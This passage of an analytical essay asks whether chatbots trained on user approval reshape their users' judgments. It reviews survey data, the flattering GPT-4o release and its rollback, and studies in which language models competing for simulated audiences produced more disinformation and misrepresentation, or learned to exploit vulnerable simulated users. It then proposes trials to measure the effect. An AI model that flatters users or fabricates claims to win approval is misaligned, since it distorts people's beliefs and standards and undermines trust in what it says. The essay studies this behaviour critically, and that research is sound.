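With a push of 0.1 and a pull-back of 0.19, a person settles 0.53 points away when AI carries none of what people hear (s = 0), 0.58 when it carries 10%, 1.05 when it carries half, and 5.3 when it carries 90%. The effect of AI's share is small until that share is large, and then it grows quickly.

For news, chatbots are still near the low end of that range. Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 10% of people across its international survey use them for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier, but only 1% call them their main source. Pew Research Center's *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT* reports that in August 2025, 75% of US adults never got news from chatbots. In another Pew poll, described in Mediaite's *Overhyped?*, 36% of Americans said they turn first to a preferred news organisation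 for information about a breaking news event, 28% to a search engine, 19% to social media, 5% to friends or family and 1% to a chatbot.

Chatbots play a larger part in personal advice than in news. KFF, a US health-policy research organisation, found in early 2026 that 32% of adults turn to AI for health information and advice, including 16% who had used it for mental health in the past year. A February survey by Pew Research Center found that one adult in ten uses chatbots for emotional support, as do one in five adults under 30 (*1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026). These uses matter more for the pull-back than the news figures suggest. Many people and outlets report the same election, but someone who has quarrelled with her sister may have only one or two friends who would tell her she was in the wrong. If she asks a chatbot instead of them, she loses much of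 the pull-back on that subject.

Recommenders already carry far more of the news. *Social media overtakes news websites globally as trust falls to record low* (The Online Citizen, 2026) reports from the Reuters Institute's annual survey that 54% of people get news from social media and video networks, 52% from television and 51% from news organisations' own sites and apps. But the formula assumes that the systems push in the same direction. If a feed shows one friend conservative activists and another friend liberal ones, the two can still argue with each other. Agreeable chatbots have a similar effect on opinions, since they confirm what each user already thinks.

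If many chatbots praise everyone's essays, everyone's tolerance for criticism shifts in the same direction, and friends who would have given a frank opinion may stop giving it or stop wanting to hear it. AI-mediated information therefore threatens the pull-back on standards more than the pull-back on political views.

It is less clear that capability drives the change. In the Reuters Institute's data, 44% of people who use chatbots trust the news they get from them, compared with 17% of non-users, and use is higher in countries where trust is higher. If better systems earn more trust, s should rise with capability. However, Press Gazette's *News publishing trends for 2026* notes that the use of chatbots for news is not rising in the UK and the US, although people there had access to the same improving models. The growth came mostly from parts of Asia, Africa, Latin America and Southern and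 Eastern Europe, where more people already got their news through platforms. Existing habits seem to have mattered more than model quality.

A chatbot can also help correct people's judgment. A third of the people who use one for news ask it to assess how reliable a source is, which helps if its assessments are accurate. But few of them can check those assessments independently. In the 27 countries where the Reuters Institute asked, 9% of people used chatbots for news and 4% said they always or often clicked through to the original source, so more than half of the users rarely or only sometimes saw it.

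### Leaving for a rival

A person who dislikes a chatbot can switch to another in seconds, and the threat of losing users gives a company a reason to improve. In Facebook's clickbait test, users who saw more low-quality posts were less active two years later, which shows that this kind of check can work, but slowly.

People leave because they are dissatisfied, so the possibility of leaving doesn't prevent changes they enjoy. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants were more likely to say they would return to a chatbot that took their side. When some users leave a flattering product, the ones who stay are those who like flattery most, and the company's next ratings come from them. Memory also makes leaving harder, because a rival has no record of the user's earlier conversations. Here, a wider range of action weakens the check more than scale does.

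Competition between companies could still help if honesty won them users. In *Moloch's Bargain*, Batu El and James Zou of Stanford University tested what happens when language models compete for an audience's approval. They had two open models with 8 billion parameters each, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about real news stories. A model wrote two versions of each message. GPT-4o-mini simulated twenty people with different personalities who chose between them, and training reinforced the version most of them preferred. In one variant, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

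With that variant, the trained models beat their untrained versions in all three tasks, scoring between 50.5% and 57.5%, where 50% is a tie. GPT-4o then checked the messages for faults. The first two columns of results below give the share of messages with each fault before and after this training. The last column gives the average relative change when the researchers repeated the experiment using both training methods and a second simulated audience, defined by traits such as age and income.

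| Fault | Qwen | Llama | Change with second audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting a product | 0.9% to 1.3% | 2.3% to 2.6% | +18% |
| Populist campaign rhetoric | 26.7% to 29.9% | 23.0% to 25.0% | +19% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.7% to 7.2% | 5.1% to 6.4% | 0% |
| Encouraging harmful behaviour on social media | 1.6% to 1.9% | 1.0% to 1.4% | −6% |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.7% to 4.8% | 7.8% to 5.5% | +9% |

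The results are weaker than the paper's abstract implies. Its most striking figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, comes from Qwen alone. Llama's disinformation fell even as its engagement rose. The abstract also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but these come from different training methods. The method with the 6.3-point gain raised misrepresentation by 5.7%, which is within the variation between repeated checks. Only populism and misrepresentation rose fairly consistently with both audiences.

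The simulated audiences could not look anything up, and they never bought a product and found that it did not match its description. El and Zou accept that real users might draw on outside knowledge and penalise fabrications. They tested one trained model on real people, who preferred its product descriptions to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, but these people could not check the descriptions either. The experiment is evidence that competition for approval does not by itself produce honesty. It does not test the effect of capability, because both models were about the same size, or evaluator-shaping, because the simulated people never changed.

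Competition rewards honesty only if customers can recognise it. A programmer finds out within a minute that a chatbot's code does not run, and can switch to another chatbot. People judging political arguments have no such test. In the persuasion experiments with debaters, the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether listeners felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. As systems take on work that their users could not do themselves, more of their output will be this hard to judge. Greater capability would then weaken competition as a check unless independent testers or experts can tell customers what they cannot assess themselves.

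### Correction by the developer

Developers can reverse a change quickly once they notice it. OpenAI began restoring the previous GPT-4o four days after it started releasing the flattering version. It acted on two days of early usage data, internal signals and feedback from users, many of whom had used a less flattering version the week before and could tell the difference.

A gradual change would not produce that reaction. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in a little under a year. A/B tests compare users' responses to a candidate with their responses to the current model. Suppose each update made replies 3% more flattering and users got used to it before the next one arrived. After five updates, replies would be 16% more flattering, but no test would have compared the newest version with the oldest, and few users would remember the oldest well enough to complain.

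OpenAI has since said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and block releases over personality or honesty problems, even when A/B tests looked good. Tests with fixed questions and a fixed pass mark don't adapt as users do, so they could detect a slow drift in the model's replies, but they would miss a change in the users. If a chatbot flattered people at a constant, tolerable level for three years, it would pass the same test every time while its users came to expect more praise from everyone.

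Detecting that kind of change is difficult even for a company that looks for it, partly because protecting users' privacy limits the available data. *Who's in Charge?* does not establish what caused the rise in potentially distorting conversations during 2025. Anthropic keeps Claude's ordinary conversations for only a limited period, so the researchers had to rely on conversations that users had rated, and privacy restrictions kept them from following one person over time.

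More capable models help developers with detection. Language models sorted the 1.5 million conversations in that research, too many for a team of people to read, and better models should make fewer mistakes classifying subtle cases. But better detection only matters if the company acts on it. OpenAI overruled the testers who had doubts about the flattering GPT-4o because users liked it. If users welcomed a change, a company would have the same reason to ignore a warning, and no wave of complaints would make it reconsider.

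### Changing the judge

The most direct way to stop a system from benefiting from changing its evaluators is to stop training it on their approval. Developers have partly done this. *Who's in Charge?* describes current post-training as going well beyond human feedback, often including artificial examples that developers generate from a written specification or "constitution" of how the model should behave. Human feedback still plays a central role, according to the paper.

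OpenAI's account of its training in 2025 describes a similar mixture of reward signals, covering whether answers were correct, helpful, safe, in line with the company's written standard (the Model Spec) and liked by users. OpenAI did not publish how it weighted these signals, so outsiders cannot tell how much influence users' approval has kept. Recommender systems have changed much less, because their owners still want clicks and watch time.

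Tests remove the problem where they apply, because a model cannot change a test's standards through flattery. A model trained this way may still learn to exploit a badly written test. Tests cover much of programming and mathematics, but almost none of the personal advice in which the worst distortions of users' beliefs and decisions occurred.

Written principles are also harder for a chatbot to change than people are, because its replies have no effect on the document during training. But people write and revise the document, partly in response to what users say they want. If users came to regard frank criticism as rude, a company might reasonably revise its principles to ask for more warmth. The change in users' attitudes would then affect training, months or years later.

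A chatbot trained by an AI judge has no human rater to change, but the judge can pass on people's preferences. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that judges told to value empathy and social harmony produced a more sycophantic chatbot than judges told to play those values down. A judge that accurately imitates human choices rewards whatever people reward. In El and Zou's experiment, for example, GPT-4o-mini did all the judging, and Llama gained an advantage of 5.9 points in simulated sales, close to its 6.2-point advantage with real people. Developers also retrain such judges from time to time on new judgements from people, who by then may have spent years using chatbots.

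Capability seems to strengthen this check. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, larger reward models were harder to exploit. A more capable judge can also assess answers that an ordinary user could not. El and Zou describe a possible market in which an AI assistant shops for a person and sellers' models compete to please the assistant. The person's tastes would then have less influence on the sellers' training. But sellers might still learn to mislead the assistant, and the assistant's developer would still want its customer to be satisfied.

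Users also still influence which version a company releases, as they did with the flattering version of GPT-4o. A company that trained a chatbot without human ratings could still select for versions that change their users, if it kept whichever one brought the most users back.

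## Observations that would settle the question

A decisive experiment would vary a system's capability or its training, and then check whether the people who judge it had changed in ways that raised its scores. Nobody seems to have published one by late 2026, though several teams have run parts of it. Five tests would separate the three positions:

1. In the size test, researchers train models of several sizes on the same user feedback with the same procedure. They give each model to a different group of people for some weeks and measure how much each group changes.
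2. In the horizon test, they keep the model the same size and vary how far ahead training credits a reply and how strongly it selects.
3. In the exchange of judges, people who have used a system for weeks and matched people who have not rate the same outputs.
4. In the long trial, researchers switch a system on for new users chosen at random, follow them for months, then withdraw it and keep following them.
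5. In the generations test, they repeat the same measurements each time a company releases a new model.

| Test | Growth position predicts | Restraint position predicts | Set-up position predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Larger models change people more, even when training credits only immediate scores | Small changes at every size | Size matters only if training credits later scores |
| Horizon | Stronger selection changes people more, even with a short horizon | Small changes at every setting | Large changes with a long horizon, almost none with myopic training |
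| Exchange of judges | Experienced users favour the system's outputs, more so for more capable systems | Equal ratings, or a gap that closes soon after use stops | A gap only for systems trained on signals that reward changing people |
| Long trial | A lasting shift, larger with a more capable system | A small shift that levels off and fades after withdrawal | A shift whose size depends on how the company trained the system |
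| Generations | The change per user grows as models improve | No trend | Rises and falls that follow changes in training |

### Size and horizon

Researchers would learn most by combining the size and horizon tests. They could train a small and a large model twice each, once with credit for the immediate rating only and once with credit for a month of later ratings, and give each of the four versions to a different group of people. If the large model changed people more than the small one under both kinds of training, the growth position would be right. If it did so only with the long horizon, the set-up position would be right about what starts the effect, and the growth position about what enlarges it. If all four groups barely changed, the sceptics would be right. The second result is plausible, since only relatively strong learners exploited the revealed incentive in the simulation by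 Krueger and colleagues.

Researchers should train each version several times, because two runs with identical settings can produce models that behave differently. Data from ten thousand users of a single trained model would show a lot about that model but little about the training method.

Williams and colleagues have run part of the size test on simulated users. They repeated their training with Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters. Problematic behaviour rose significantly in these too, so the problem is not limited to one small model. But they tuned the training less thoroughly for Gemma and regard the results as a lower bound, so the results don't show whether larger models do worse. The simulated users also had no lasting preferences for the models to change.

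Researchers can also skip the training and set a model's behaviour by hand, which isolates the behaviour's effect on people. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* describes two such randomised trials in the UK. The researchers found a direction in the activations of Llama 3.1 70B, an open model. Adding it made the model's replies warmer and more personal, and subtracting it made them colder. They prepared five versions, from very cold to very warm. In one trial, 2,028 adults were to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the other, 1,506 adults had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

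In the first session, people found the warm versions 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth session the gap was 4 points, because people had tired of the warm versions and taken to the cold ones. Yet people who used the warm versions were about 6 points sadder when conversations ended and became more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. A company that trained on ratings from experienced users would therefore have less reason to make its chatbot warm than one that trained on first impressions. A company that trained on return visits might have more. That favours the set-up position, but the researchers did not train a model on its users' reactions, so they could not measure how strongly selection would act on those reactions.

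Appeal and attachment both peaked at moderate warmth, so a system capable of more warmth would gain nothing by using it. This result supports the sceptics.

### Exchanging the judges

The most direct test of whether a system reshapes its judges is to have people who have used a chatbot for weeks and matched newcomers rate the same replies. Neither group knows which system wrote them. If the experienced users rate the chatbot's replies higher, the difference comes from the raters. If both groups give equal ratings, the chatbot's high scores come from answering well or from catering to preferences people already had.

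Suppose that experienced users of a chatbot rate its replies 72 out of 100 on average, while newcomers rate them 66. Both groups also rate replies from a rival chatbot that neither has used, and the experienced users give it 60 while the newcomers give it 58. Of the 6-point gap on the first chatbot, 2 points are then general leniency towards chatbots and 4 are specific to that chatbot's style. If using the chatbot caused both the leniency and the preference for its style, both count as shaping, because both bring more thumbs-ups. But the company's A/B tests, which compare one version of the chatbot with another, would detect only the 4 points.

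People who keep using a flattering chatbot for two months probably liked flattery beforehand, and matching them with other people by age, education and interests would not control for this. Researchers can avoid the problem by randomly assigning who uses the chatbot, then exchanging the judges at the end of a long trial. They should also include replies with known faults, such as an essay review that overlooks an obvious flaw. Users who have only learned to read the chatbot's style should still notice the flaw, while users whose standards have fallen might not mind it.

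Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, came close to this test using public votes from Chatbot Arena, where voters compare replies from two anonymous models and can prefer one, call a tie or mark both as bad. They kept only the 1,260,967 votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, on pairs of models that had not changed. For the same pair, the share of votes marking both replies as bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an average of 17.1%. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that received many votes in both years.

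The voters seem to have changed. Individual voters became harsher over time, and people who started voting later were harsher from their first recorded vote. The increase in harshness remained after the researchers accounted for the language, content and difficulty of the prompts, so a shift to harder questions does not seem to explain it. Chen and colleagues think people judge a model against the progress of AI in general, so a model that doesn't change seems to get worse.

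This change lowered the systems' scores, the opposite of what shaping would do, and it fits the sceptics' view that people's other experiences keep their standards up. But it concerns general quality, and a programmer could demand better code every month while also coming to expect more praise for her own. In 2024, the stronger model in each pair kept the same share of the votes that picked a winner, showing no sign of a shift in taste between strong and weak models. Chen and colleagues did not sort the models by how much they flatter.

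Researchers could still check whether votes drifted towards the models that flatter more. The public log of votes contains no text, but many of the models have openly released weights, so researchers can run them today and score how much each one flatters. This test would fall short of a proper exchange of judges, because nobody recorded which chatbots the voters used elsewhere. The log also identifies voters by network address, so several people in one office may look like a single voter.

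In the trial described in *Tailored to you* (2026), people found a chatbot more competent and useful with each session and felt closer to it, whichever version they used. Its replies may have improved as people learned what to ask, or people may have become more generous judges. The researchers could have distinguished these explanations by having newcomers rate the same replies at the end.

### The long trial

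A long trial needs to assign new users at random to three groups. One never gets the system, one keeps it throughout, and one loses it after some months. Gauthier and colleagues did part of this when they switched X's algorithm on for seven weeks, but they surveyed people while it was still on.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) reports a follow-up, four weeks after the trial, with 65 people who had used a companion chatbot and 65 who had played word games. Fourteen said they had continued with the chatbot, and 40 said they had continued with the word games. This is decent evidence that the chatbot was less habit-forming than word games, but the trial could not show whether the chatbot was more habit-forming than doing nothing.

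In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) report a trial they ran with OpenAI that was closer to everyday use. They randomly assigned 981 people to talk to ChatGPT at least five minutes a day for 28 days, about personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice. Over the trial, the share who said they would choose AI for discussing personal matters rose from 25.4% to 31.9%. It rose by 11.6 percentage points in the personal group and 9.5 in the free-choice group, but fell by 1.2 in the impersonal group.

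Because the topics were randomly assigned, the personal conversations probably caused most of the difference. People who become more willing to take problems to a chatbot will probably use it more, which would benefit a company that keeps whichever version brings people back. That is close to evaluator-shaping. But the researchers recorded only what people said they would choose. They didn't check what people later did or follow up after the daily conversations stopped. Only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled completed enough of the trial to count, and people who disliked the conversations may have been more likely to drop out.

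Shi and colleagues' laboratory experiments show how much a result can depend on the comparison group. People talked for five minutes about an emotional experience with either an AI or a human stranger. Afterwards, 70.1% of the AI group and 45.5% of the stranger group said they would choose an AI next time, and the researchers conclude that talking to an AI makes people more willing to do so again. But according to the published counts, 67.7% of the AI group and 62.2% of the stranger group had already preferred an AI beforehand. The wording of the question changed slightly, but the AI conversation seems to have changed people's preferences very little. Most of the difference between the groups arose because talking to a stranger made people more willing to talk to one.

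The trial's length matters too. Suppose the system pushes by 0.1 points a week, as in the earlier example, and researchers withdraw it after 13 weeks and wait another half-year. Almost nothing would remain if every push fades by 19% a week, and about 0.2 points would remain under the other two assumptions about fading. Withdrawal would therefore show whether part of the change lasts. It would not show whether that part fades by 1% a week or never fades, although the two lead to very different shifts after ten years of use.

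### Comparing generations

The Arena votes show a problem with the generations test. If people become harsher every month, their ratings of a 2024 model in 2024 and a 2026 model in 2026 are not comparable. Chen and colleagues address this by having people judge some unchanged models in every period. They estimated each month's harshness from votes on other models, and adjusting for it reduced the average rise in "both are bad" votes from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

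Researchers have begun to track how AI systems change, which is easier than tracking their users. The team behind the steering trials had GPT-4.1 score 100 leading models released between 2023 and 2025 on how much they try to build a relationship with the user. Scores rose by 0.95 points a year on a scale from 1 to 10. The median 2025 model was about as warm as the team's Llama model at 28% of the full dose of warmth. But warmer models may not have changed their users, and the year of user ratings in *Who's in Charge?* does not follow individuals.

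Even with a perfect measurement of users, the growth and set-up positions would be hard to separate here, because a new model usually differs from the last in scale, post-training and features such as memory at the same time. A rising trend would count against the sceptics, but explaining the rise would require a size test or a company's account of what it changed.

### How many people a test needs

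Suppose one group uses a system, another does not, and researchers compare the averages. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations, at the usual 5% significance level, they need

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 16/d²

people in each group. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. Halving the effect quadruples the number of people. The table uses the unrounded value of 15.7.

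| Effect (s.d.) | People per group | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63 | About the smallest effect that the companion-chatbot follow-up could reliably detect |
| 0.12 | 1,100 | The shift in opinions when Gauthier and colleagues switched X's algorithm on |
| 0.05 | 6,300 | Moves someone from the middle of 100 people to 52nd place |
| 0.02 | 39,000 | One person in 50 changes by a full standard deviation and nobody else changes |

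A null result rules out only effects that the study could have detected. A trial with 65 people per group would usually miss an effect of 0.2 s.d., which is larger than the one on X. The groups in which Gauthier and colleagues switched the algorithm off had 1,841 and 1,918 people, enough to detect an effect of about 0.09 s.d. by this formula, and a slightly smaller one after adjusting for what they already knew about each person. Their null result is therefore only weak evidence against a reversal of a quarter of the 0.12 s.d. effect, which would be 0.03 s.d.

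The opposite worry is that significant effects found in small groups tend to be exaggerated. The groups in which the algorithm was switched on had only 626 and 580 people. With the adjustments, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.043, so only an estimate above about 0.084 would count as significant. If the true effect were 0.05, such a study would find a significant result about one time in five, and those results would average about 0.11. The published 0.12 is therefore compatible with a true effect less than half as large. The result still has some value, but a repeat of the study would probably find a smaller effect.

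The size test is harder still, because it has to detect the difference between two models' effects. Suppose a model shifts its users by 0.12 s.d. and one trained with ten times the computation shifts them 15% more, in line with the earlier persuasion results. Detecting that difference of 0.018 s.d. takes about 48,000 people per group. If the models differed a thousandfold in computation and each tenfold step added the same amount, the difference would be 0.054 s.d. and the test would need about 5,400 people per group. Researchers should therefore compare models that differ greatly in training computation.

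In practice, these sample sizes would need to be larger. In the X experiment, about 85% of people said they had stuck to their assigned feed. If the rest had not, the measured effect would shrink by 15% and the study would need 38% more people. To allow for friends who influence one another, researchers could assign whole schools to a system. If schools had 500 pupils each and differences between schools made up 1% of the variation, detecting an effect of 0.12 s.d. would take about 6,500 people per group, six times as many as if people were assigned individually.

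Outside researchers would also struggle to recruit enough people. YouGov contacted 13,265 people to find the 1,206 users of X's chronological feed who completed the experiment. At that rate, recruiting two groups of 39,000 would require contacting about 860,000 people. A platform could easily study groups that large. If the video company that tested session-long training on 40 million users had surveyed 1% of them, split evenly between the two versions, it could have detected a difference in tastes as small as 0.009 standard deviations.

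Researchers can detect effects concentrated in a few people with a much smaller trial if they know whom to test. About 16 people per group would be enough to detect a change of one standard deviation if researchers could identify in advance people like the 2% of users whom the chatbot learned to exploit in the experiment by Williams and colleagues. Since they usually can't, a large trial should report how many people changed a great deal, as well as the average change.

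### Who can take part

The comparison group of people who don't use AI is shrinking. According to *Tailored to you*, about a quarter of surveyed US adults and over half of surveyed UK adults use AI daily. People who still avoid it are unusual, and it may already influence them through their friends, newspapers and workplaces.

Researchers can instead delay a new feature, such as memory, for a random group of existing users. This compares more exposure with less, so like experiments that switch off a feed, it cannot detect effects that earlier use has already had on both groups. Researchers can also encourage a random half of light users to use a chatbot more. If only one person in five changes their behaviour in response, the average effect is one-fifth as large and the trial needs 25 times as many people, or about 27,000 per group to detect an effect of 0.12 s.d. on those who change.

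Simulated users are poor substitutes for real ones, though they are cheap and cannot be harmed. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators based on language models with 451 people on the same tasks. The simulators were too cooperative, showed little realistic frustration and gave more positive feedback than people did. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) checked simulated customers against real purchases and found that the simulations could not represent the particular people whose willingness to buy declined.

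These errors matter because frustration and leaving are two of the checks that sceptics rely on. A training experiment with users who never leave will tend to overstate how far a system can push them. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) studies the related problem of how the choice of simulator affects how well the trained assistant works with real people.

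Experiments on real people raise an ethical problem because they succeed by changing their participants. Some changes, such as in taste in music or tolerance for blunt comments on an essay, are mild enough to study with consent. The steering trials had ethics approval and informed consent, and researchers monitored participants throughout. The size and horizon tests are harder to justify, because researchers would be training a system on people without knowing what it would learn to do to them. They could limit the risk by filtering replies for harm, stopping early if participants got worse, and excluding people in distress. But excluding people in distress would remove many of the people a system might change most, so an ethical trial would probably understate the worst effects.

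Participants also need to know that a study may affect them, but the warning may put them on guard. Researchers could tell everyone, including the comparison group, that the study concerns changes in taste, without saying which changes they expect.

### What companies could release

Companies already run random tests on millions of people and keep records for years, so they could carry out most of this work at modest cost. The most useful releases would be:

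- Ratings of a fixed set of replies, gathered every few months from both new and long-standing users, with the same replies each time.
- Results of long tests in which a random group goes without a feature, including tests that found nothing.
- The share of a model's training that depends on user ratings or return visits, and the horizon over which training credits them.
- Old versions of models, kept available and unchanged, so that outsiders can use them as references.
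- Records of which items a recommender offered and which ones people chose, including some offered at random.

The last of these would let outsiders try the forecasting method that Carroll and colleagues tested only in simulation. The method has to predict users' choices under a recommender that nobody has used yet, so it needs records from many different recommenders. Platforms probably have such records, because they test many versions of their recommenders.

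Privacy is an obstacle, but companies would not have to publish anyone's conversations. They could calculate the change in each person's ratings internally and publish only averages and the number of people whose ratings changed a lot. Even a count might identify someone if the kind of user is rare, so the groups would have to be large.

Outside researchers would have to trust those calculations. A company could run twenty tests and publish the three most flattering ones. If it had to register each test and its measures publicly beforehand, outsiders could see what it had left out. A regulator could require this, along with an independent check on a sample of the records. Researchers can also check more when a company cooperates. OpenAI gave Shi and colleagues access to the conversations, so they could check what people had talked about. Gauthier and colleagues worked without X's cooperation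 and had to take most participants' word that they had kept to the assigned feed.
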